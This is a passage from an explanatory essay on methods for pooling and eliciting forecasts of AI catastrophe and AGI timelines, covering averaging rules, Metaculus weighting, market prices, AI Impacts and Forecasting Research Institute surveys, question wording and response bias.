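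Extremizing moves a combined forecast further from a prior, to account for forecasters holding different evidence. People forecasting human extinction by AI share most of their evidence, so there is much less reason to extremize their forecasts in either direction. They also start from different priors, and nobody knows the right one. An extremized aggregate of their forecasts is suspect unless whoever made it can say which prior they used and what independent evidence the forecasters had.

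### Two good doctors and a bad average

Averaging perfectly calibrated forecasts can also produce a miscalibrated one. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with two experts and three equally likely situations. Suppose the experts are doctors and the situations are three kinds of patient, whose true chances of having a hidden disease are 10%, 50% and 70%. The first doctor can't tell the first two kinds apart and says 30% for both. The second can't tell the last two apart and says 60% for both.

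| Kind of patient | First doctor | Second doctor | Linear pool | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

Both doctors are calibrated. For example, 30% of the patients to whom the first doctor gives a 30% chance of illness are ill. But the average of their forecasts is not calibrated, since only 10% of the patients with an average of 20% are ill. Extremizing around 50%, which means pushing the averages away from 50%, would improve the averages for A and C but make the one for B worse. Extremizing around the overall rate of illness, 43%, would move all three in the right direction, but each needs a different amount, so no single power would correct all three.

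In this example, Tang and Zhang recover the true chances by working backwards from which patients each doctor lumps together and how common each kind of patient is. An ideal aggregate requires knowing how the experts' information overlaps, which a list of percentages doesn't show. For forecasts of a one-off catastrophe, there is also no record from which to learn it.

### Updating on shared evidence

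The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose all five forecasters learn of an AI accident and agree that it is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten. An analyst could pool the updated forecasts or update the old aggregate, and it would be odd if the two results differed.

With the geometric mean of odds, it makes no difference whether forecasts are pooled before or after they are updated on news. If the news multiplies each of the five forecasters' odds by ten, it also multiplies their geometric mean by ten, so both orders give 26.4%. Statisticians say that this rule commutes with Bayesian updating. With the linear pool, updating first gives 37.6% and pooling first gives 60.4%. Pooling first fixes the weight of each forecaster's view before the news arrives, although the news should change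 how much weight each view deserves.

The property no longer holds if the pooled forecast is extremized. With a power of 1.5, the two routes give 17.7% and 6.4%, because extremizing after the update counts the shared news one and a half times instead of once.

### The case for the linear pool

The linear pool is still the correct rule for someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters has the right model of the world but has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability is the mean, 13.2%. Many disagreements about AI fit this description fairly well, because the forecasters seem to be working from rival theories more than from noisy readings of the same theory.

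The Brier score of the linear pool, or mean forecast, is never worse than the average of the forecasters' own scores, whatever the outcome. Alur and colleagues use this fact to explain why averaging helps. The gain equals the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.035 for the five here. If the catastrophe happens, the linear pool scores 0.753 and the forecasters average 0.788. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee and would score a worse 0.932 in that case, although it would do better than the linear pool if the catastrophe did not happen.

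The pooling method also affects whether forecasts for separate causes add up to a sensible total. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance from AI and 9% from everything else, while another gives 9% and 1%. They agree that the total is 10%. The linear pool gives 5% for each cause, which preserves that total. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in total after rounding, which neither forecaster believes. The linear pool is therefore the better choice when risks are pooled cause by cause and then added up. With another method, the total at least needs checking.

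A few very high answers can dominate the mean, even if they come from people who misunderstood the question or wanted to make a point.

### The Metaculus community prediction

Metaculus bases its community prediction on the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency. Some users forecast once and never return, so without the weighting, old forecasts would accumulate on an active question and the aggregate would lag behind the news.

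The platform's help pages have given the formula for yes-or-no questions as follows, though Metaculus revises its methods and the details may have changed. Take each user's latest forecast, number the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest, and give the *n*th one a weight proportional to

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half of the total. With a hundred forecasters, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight, and the oldest fifty together have under 4%. The order of arrival matters just as much on questions with few forecasters. If the five forecasts arrived in rising order, with the 50% last, the weighted median would be 10%. In falling order it would be 1%, so the order alone can change the community prediction tenfold.

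Little news bears directly on a question about extinction, so this rule may mostly reflect who visited the page lately. The community prediction can move even if nobody has changed their mind.

For questions about dates, Metaculus's help pages describe a weighted average of the forecasters' probability curves instead of a weighted median. If that is right, Metaculus combines forecasts of AGI dates differently from yes-or-no forecasts of disaster.

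Metaculus has retired a second aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records and then extremized the result. The Effective Altruism Forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes weighting by past performance as really hard to pull off. Simple averages keep matching more complex ones, a finding forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle, because the weights are themselves estimates. A user who has an excellent record after thirty questions may have been lucky, and giving that user extra weight would then add error. For forecasts of extinction, the weights would also have to come from very different questions, most of them with short deadlines.

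### Is a market price an average belief?

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the platform is not a prediction market. A prediction market combines forecasts through its price, without a pooling formula. The price settles where the number of "yes" contracts people want to buy matches the number they want to sell, and it depends on how much each person bets.

Suppose the five forecasters trade a contract that pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens, and each has the same amount of money. If they have logarithmic utility, a particular form of caution about risk, each bets an amount proportional to the gap between their own probability and the price. Purchases and sales then balance at a price of 13.2 cents, which is exactly the linear pool. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz derived this result in 2006, and it is the strongest argument for reading a price as an average belief.

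When traders have different amounts of money, the price is an average of their forecasts weighted by wealth. If the 50% forecaster has four times as much money as each of the others, the price rises to 27 cents. Wealth might be a rough sign of skill if traders earned it on the same market, but they also bring money from elsewhere.

The result also changes with the traders' attitude to risk. Charles Manski considered traders who stake their whole budget whenever they see a profit. With equal budgets, the price of the same contract is 20 cents. If each trader has a dollar, the one optimist about "yes" can buy five contracts at that price, and the four sceptics, who pay 80 cents for a contract on "no", can together buy five. The price means that traders with a fifth of the money believe the contract is worth more than 20 cents. It gives very little information about how much more, and the sceptics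 could all lower their forecasts to zero without changing it.

The same five beliefs can lead to a price of 13, 20 or 27 cents. Fees and thin trading move real prices further, as does the cost of tying up money for years, which matters most for distant catastrophes.

A market price can also leave out information that outsiders have. Alur and colleagues compared their AI system with market prices on 1,610 questions. The market was more accurate than the system, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. A price on a busy market with a near deadline is usually a good forecast, even if it doesn't match the traders' average belief.

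### Averaging curves instead of numbers

Forecasts are harder to pool when the answers are dates, because each forecaster's answer is a curve of cumulative probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe how AI Impacts turns questionnaire answers into a statement such as "50% by 2047", the 2023 survey's result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Each respondent gives three estimates of when a milestone will arrive. Half give the number of years until the chance that it has arrived reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it arrives within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts then drop sets of answers in which the probability falls over time, which can't happen with a cumulative probability. They also convert calendar years into numbers of years, so "2033" becomes ten years.

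Next they fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, which starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Finally they take the mean of all the curves at each year *t*, giving equal weight to the two ways of asking:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

This method also uses the linear pool, averaging the researchers' probabilities for each year. If one researcher gives the milestone an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the aggregate is 45% by 2040. The published date is the year when the aggregate reaches 50%. It may be a year that no respondent named, and it isn't the mean or median of the years they named.

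Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few extreme answers would dominate the mean. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100,000,000 years. One such answer among a thousand adds 100,000 years to the mean. In the 2023 data, among respondents who named years, the mean time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because a person who says "never" contributes roughly zero in every year that matters, and the exact number recorded for "never" makes no difference.

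### How far the choices move the dates

Adamczewski rebuilt this analysis to see which steps matter. The choice of curve looked like a serious weakness, because a gamma curve has only two parameters and generally can't pass through three points. The usual fitting method sometimes matched only two of them. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. These fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

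He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the aggregate hardly moved. Trying other standard distributions and a better fitting method also had little effect. He admits he doesn't fully understand why, given how bad some of the individual fits were, though most were acceptable. This is reassuring about one of the survey's more arbitrary steps.

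The pooling rule had a large effect. Taking the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean made the aggregate lower in the early years and higher in the late ones. This is because a minority who expect the milestone soon raise the mean early on, and a minority who think it may take centuries lower it later. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain.

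His summary figures also combine HLMI, which is about tasks, with the survey's separate question about automating every occupation:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of gamma curves, all tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean of gamma curves, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median of flexible curves, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

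The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from adding the occupations question. When Adamczewski kept the two questions apart, his method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the original one. The pooling rule mainly affects the ends of the curve, and the year 2843 is the clearest case. If a fifth of respondents put the chance of full automation near zero for centuries, the mean of all the curves can't pass 80% until some of their curves rise, even if everyone else has been at 100% since 2100.

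Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it largely for convenience, because taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. A mean of the curves reflects disagreement, since its total variance is the forecasters' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to each of these two sources, neither of which is visible in a single median date.

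The narrow band around the published AI Impacts curves shows how precisely the survey measured the average curve, though readers can easily mistake it for agreement among respondents. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample, not to any convergence in views. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Even the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. He would rather see the survey reported as "20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103" than as a single year, and he wants the chart to show the spread of individual answers.

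AI Impacts combines forecasts differently for its two most quoted results. It gets the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from a mean of probabilities, but its headline figure for extinction or disempowerment is a median. If the 2024 survey had also used a mean for the risk question, its headline figure would have been 18.3% instead of 10%.

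## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

How researchers ask a question can change the answer far more than the choice between a mean and a median, which can nearly double a published risk. Differences in the question have moved the expected date of full automation by half a century and the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

### Every task or every occupation

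AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways. It asks one random group of respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every *task*. It asks another group about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

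The dates at which the aggregate reaches 50% are nowhere near each other. Grace and colleagues give them for 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio for December 2024:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order of the dates is even odder than the gap between them, because full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs, yet their answers contradict each other.

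Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents expect HLMI so much sooner than full automation of labour, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse might give an earlier date with that assumption than without it. But in the 2023 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour only a 20% chance by 2051. For disruption alone to explain this gap, they would have to put the chance of a major disruption by 2051 at 60% or more, since a 40% chance of no disruption multiplied by a 50% chance of HLMI gives 20%.

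The questions also come in a different order. Before respondents estimate when all occupations will be automated, they estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may remind them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

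Respondents may also associate occupations with physical work, which they expect machines to learn late. The jobs they suggested would be automated last give this explanation only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

The last possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption and gave the date by which they expect employers to have replaced everyone. That mistake is easy to make. Even Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to leave deployment out.

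Adamczewski merges the two questions into one range, treating them as two attempts to measure the same belief. This makes sense if the two wordings bias the answers in different directions. But if one group misread its question, its answers shouldn't count, and the merged date is wrong by decades. Nobody can tell from the published dates which is the case.

### Naming years or giving probabilities

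The format of the answer affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the event is within a given number of years. In 2023, forecasts of HLMI reached a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years) in the first group and by 2057 (34 years) in the second.

Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight in the published date of 2047 because they don't know which is more accurate. Fixed periods also produced later dates in their earlier surveys, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years on the page assume the sensible answers lie in that range, while respondents who name years get no such hint.

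The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was closer than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than of when they expect HLMI.

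### Percentages and "1 in X"

AI Impacts also varies the wording of its question on extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. One version is about future AI advances in general (median 5% in 2023), another is about "human inability to control" advanced AI (10%), and a third adds a limit of 100 years (5%). The median was highest for the second version, although losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Psychologists have found the same error in many other settings, where people sometimes judge a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it.

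A factor of two is modest given how much the answers vary, and AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust across the variants. But all the variants ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show the effect of changing the answer format.

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats, and reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), their account of a forecasting tournament. When people gave a percentage, the median estimate was 5%. When the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

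Either number could be the distorted one. Asking for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and those who mean "very unlikely" may type 5 because it looks small. The lightning example suggests that an appropriate answer has a lot of zeros. Both the unit and the examples changed between the formats, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey at AI Impacts, doubts that the problem affects her results much. She argues that a researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5. But 5% was also the public's median in the percentage format. If the people in the two formats had similar beliefs, many who would have said "one in millions" in the other format gave answers as high as 5% in this one.

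Grace's other arguments are better. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too had been trying to express a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had barely considered them. If a few examples of rare events were enough to correct people's estimates, the first group should have seen some by now and lowered theirs. Grace also knows of only one observation of the effect, and AI researchers work with probabilities more than most people do.

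The lower figure is hard to accept as a considered estimate. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, so its risk of extinction is very roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would make humans more than a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, even with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The experiment suggests that many people have no settled number in mind and work one out from whatever the form provides. It doesn't show that the public's real estimate is tiny.

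### A share of votes reported as a chance

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally presented the average expert's estimate for this scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which the survey had not asked for.

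A vote share is a different quantity from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

When a question asks what share of a panel will choose an option, the best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway, because some people will judge any progress to be rapid. She therefore expects the share to be either 90% or 20%, but she has to enter one number.

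If the penalty is the squared error, her best answer is the mean of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% = 36.1\%$$

If the penalty is the absolute error, her best answer is the median, which is 20%, because the share is more likely than not to be 20%. The same belief of 23% leads to an answer of 36% under squared error, which is the rule the institute uses for this question.

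A reader of the report has the opposite problem, which is to work back from the answer to the belief. Let *a* be the answer, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the shares that the panellist expects with and without rapid progress. Under squared error, her belief *r* is

$$r = \frac{a - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

If she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress a chance of only about 4%. If she expects half the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise, the same answer means 46%. It means 23% only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. The survey didn't ask panellists for *s*₁ and *s*₀, so nobody can do this calculation for the real answers.

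It's unclear whether panellists answered the question as written. With the scenario descriptions, it ran to about three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. Anyone who missed the part about votes would have given the chance of rapid progress, which is what the report claimed to present. The published average probably mixes those answers with forecasts of the vote, in unknown proportions.

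Critics pointed this out soon after publication. Researchers at the institute replied that they need questions with answers they can score to learn who forecasts well, and that people will still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that asking about the panel separates an unusually stubborn member's views from everyone else's. If a member would call any future "rapid", that member's prediction of what colleagues will say is more useful than the member's own verdict. They added that this was one question among many, and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

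The first argument is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question, which could have been asked alongside it without being scored. The argument about Bob works only if a reader can tell what Bob thinks of his colleagues. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who expects the panel to vote more or less at random.

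The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

It also agreed to make clear that respondents chose the *best match* of three scenarios, which is a weaker claim than saying the scenario will come true. Even the slow scenario was fairly ambitious, with household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panellist who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no option for that and had to predict votes for "slow" instead. Critics thought that calling this scenario "slow" would lead respondents to treat a lot of progress as normal. A co-author of the report replied that some people thought the slow scenario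 was barely an advance on existing systems, or had even happened already. If so, the panellists' answers reflect disagreement about what AI can already do as well as about its future.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

Misreporting isn't needed for two forecasts to look comparable when they aren't. It is enough for both questions to use the word "catastrophe".

The research group MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, the highest being "catastrophic". IDM, an Australian trade publication,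 reported that they judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

In this study, a catastrophe is an event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. As Insider.gr notes, the Forecasting Research Institute counts only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times the study's threshold for deaths.

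Familiar events show how far apart the two thresholds are. Covid-19 killed several million people, which is well over the MIT threshold but about a hundredth of the institute's. Hurricane Katrina caused losses of more than $100 billion, or about a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

Every event that meets the institute's definition also meets the MIT one, but the reverse is rarely true. A person could therefore accept two very different probabilities for 2030 without contradiction, the MIT experts' 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and the figure of less than 0.5% from the AI models in Tim Harford's column.

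Dividing AI risk into 24 categories also affects the result. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap, since one cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure between companies. The combined chance could be anywhere from the highest single figure to near certainty, depending on how often the experts had the same event in mind under different headings.

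The experts also estimated the risks with cost-effective countermeasures in place. All 24 estimates fell, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two could pass $100 billion gradually, through extra emissions or lost wages, without a disaster on any particular date.

IDM reports that many systems for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Whether that judgment applies here depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe in those systems. IDM also mentions a forecasting tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. That figure and the study's are for different events and deadlines and came from different people, so a reader can't infer anything from one being lower.

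### Two Metaculus questions about general AI

Metaculus tries to avoid ambiguity by replacing a broad term with a list of tests. It has two well-known questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general" AI and one on the first "general AI system". Both require a single system to pass everything on the list, so that a developer can't win by bolting together four specialised programs. Metaculus sometimes amends its questions, but these are the main criteria:

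| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges trying hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a wide-ranging academic test, with at least 75% in every subject |
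| Problem-solving | Beat 75% of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware |

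The second list is harder in every row, and forecasters have generally expected it to take several years longer. The largest difference is the model car. A forecaster who thinks software will soon match people at every task done on a screen but robots will lag behind should give an earlier date for the first question than for the second.

In both cases, the forecast date is when a system passes the *last* test. If a system had an independent 80% chance of passing each of four tests by a given year, it would have only a 41% chance of passing all four by then. The tests aren't independent, because a better model tends to do better on all of them, but the date still depends on the last one passed.

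The last test to be passed may not be the most important one. A company may have no commercial reason to run a powerful model on a 1980s Atari game under the stated conditions, but somebody has to do it. The limit on SAT papers is also hard to meet, because models learn from huge collections of web pages that probably include more than ten of them. The "weakly general" question could therefore be resolved well after most people think such a system exists.

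The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI comes closer than either Metaculus question to requiring that AI can do a person's job. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. HLMI is stricter on cost and scope, since the machines must be cheaper than people and must also do physical tasks.

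These definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard. A system with no robotic skills could meet the panel's definition but fail the second Metaculus question because it couldn't assemble the model car. Another system could assemble the car and pass the exams but still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years therefore won't convert one source's "date of AGI" into another's.

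### Dates that assume AGI arrives

The panel's latest AGI forecast, from April and May 2026, is often quoted as 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen *if* it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

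The 2050 date is conditional on the panel recognising AGI this century, and there is about a 20% probability that it won't. The institute's own heading combines the probability and the date into a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to read as a 50% chance by that year.

To get the overall chance by a year *t*, multiply the chance that the event happens before 2100 by the conditional chance that it has happened by *t*:

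$$P(T \le t) = P(T \le 2100) \times P(T \le t \mid T \le 2100)$$

For 2050, this gives 80% × 50% = 40%. The other two dates change in the same way:

| Year | Chance if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Drawing a straight line between those points gives a date of 2057 or 2058. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the forecast date seem seven or eight years earlier than it is.

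The multiplication is exact for one person's forecasts but only approximate for medians, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 10% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 90%, 8% and 20%, with a median of 20%. If their conditional answers had been 50%, 90% and 10%, the two medians would not change, but the median overall chance would be 50%.

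The rough figure of 40% is probably not as far off as those examples. People who are more confident that AGI will arrive tend to expect it sooner, and if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, the product of the medians would be exactly right. The institute could settle this by multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median.

AI Impacts' date of 2042 is also conditional, since respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. It can't be corrected in the same way, because AI Impacts didn't ask them how likely that was.

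## Whose beliefs do the surveys, panels and platforms report?

Each source of forecasts draws on a different group. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published papers, the Forecasting Research Institute selects a panel, and Metaculus and the betting markets accept anyone who chooses to take part. Pollsters ask the general public, most of whom have never made a numerical forecast of this kind.

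### Researchers who publish papers

In December 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations for its fourth survey to 19,874 email addresses, trying to reach researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, about 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing those it had invited by mistake.

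In total, 1,489 people answered the question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which came in three wordings. Their mean answer was 18.2%, practically the same as the mean for the general wording alone, which had a median of 10%. Overall, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Many people who write conference papers don't build the most advanced AI. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. It's unclear which way this shifts the result. AI Impacts reports that industry and university respondents to the 2023 survey each had a median of at least 5%. However, "industry" covers far more than the few leading companies.

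Researchers who want the views of people at those companies mostly have to rely on volunteers. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and admits that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, which the AI Impacts survey can't show, but they don't show how many.

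### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't answer. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks. Those researchers may never have opened the survey, lilly argued, and would have answered it differently.

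A response rate of 10% is ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. An ordinary response rate can still produce a biased sample if people's reasons for ignoring the invitation are related to their opinions.

AI Impacts tries to prevent that through how it invites researchers. It writes to each one individually, pays respondents (about $50 each), sends reminders, and in 2023 described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions that year left without answering any. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2022, Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was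 not a careful experiment.

Some groups responded less often than others. In 2023, women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher estimates of the risk than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

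In the most convincing check, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that median.

The check still doesn't show what non-respondents think. Among researchers who have barely considered the matter, those who feel vaguely uneasy may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they had declined. Only twelve used it, and two of them objected partly because they expected such research to lead to outcomes such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies are too few to show how common that motive is, and most of the other checks come from 2023, when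 the response rate was 15%.

A short calculation shows how much bias the 2024 result could survive. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. If they make up a share *s* of the respondents, their share *p* of all the researchers invited is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

With *s* = 51%, a *k* of just 1.05 brings *p* below 50%. The headline median of 10% would therefore be too high if worried researchers were only 5% more likely to respond than the rest. A *k* of 2 brings *p* down to 34%. The claim that a large minority of AI researchers see a risk of at least 10% is much less sensitive to differences in response rates. Worried researchers would have to respond at more than nine times the rate of the rest for that minority to be only a tenth of those invited.

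### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its experts instead of writing to every author it can find. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 with roughly 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel covers subjects a survey of AI authors leaves out, but its results depend on the institute's judgement about who counts as an expert. AI researchers are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skills, as Grace and colleagues admit about their own respondents.

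The same people answer in several rounds, or "waves", so the institute can tell whether results shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. It asked in 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

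The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These rises were small because most of the larger individual changes cancelled out. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown the average rise but not these individual changes. The comparison leaves out anyone who dropped out in the meantime.

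The 2026 waves also show how the three groups differ:

| Median forecast, or share of the group | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

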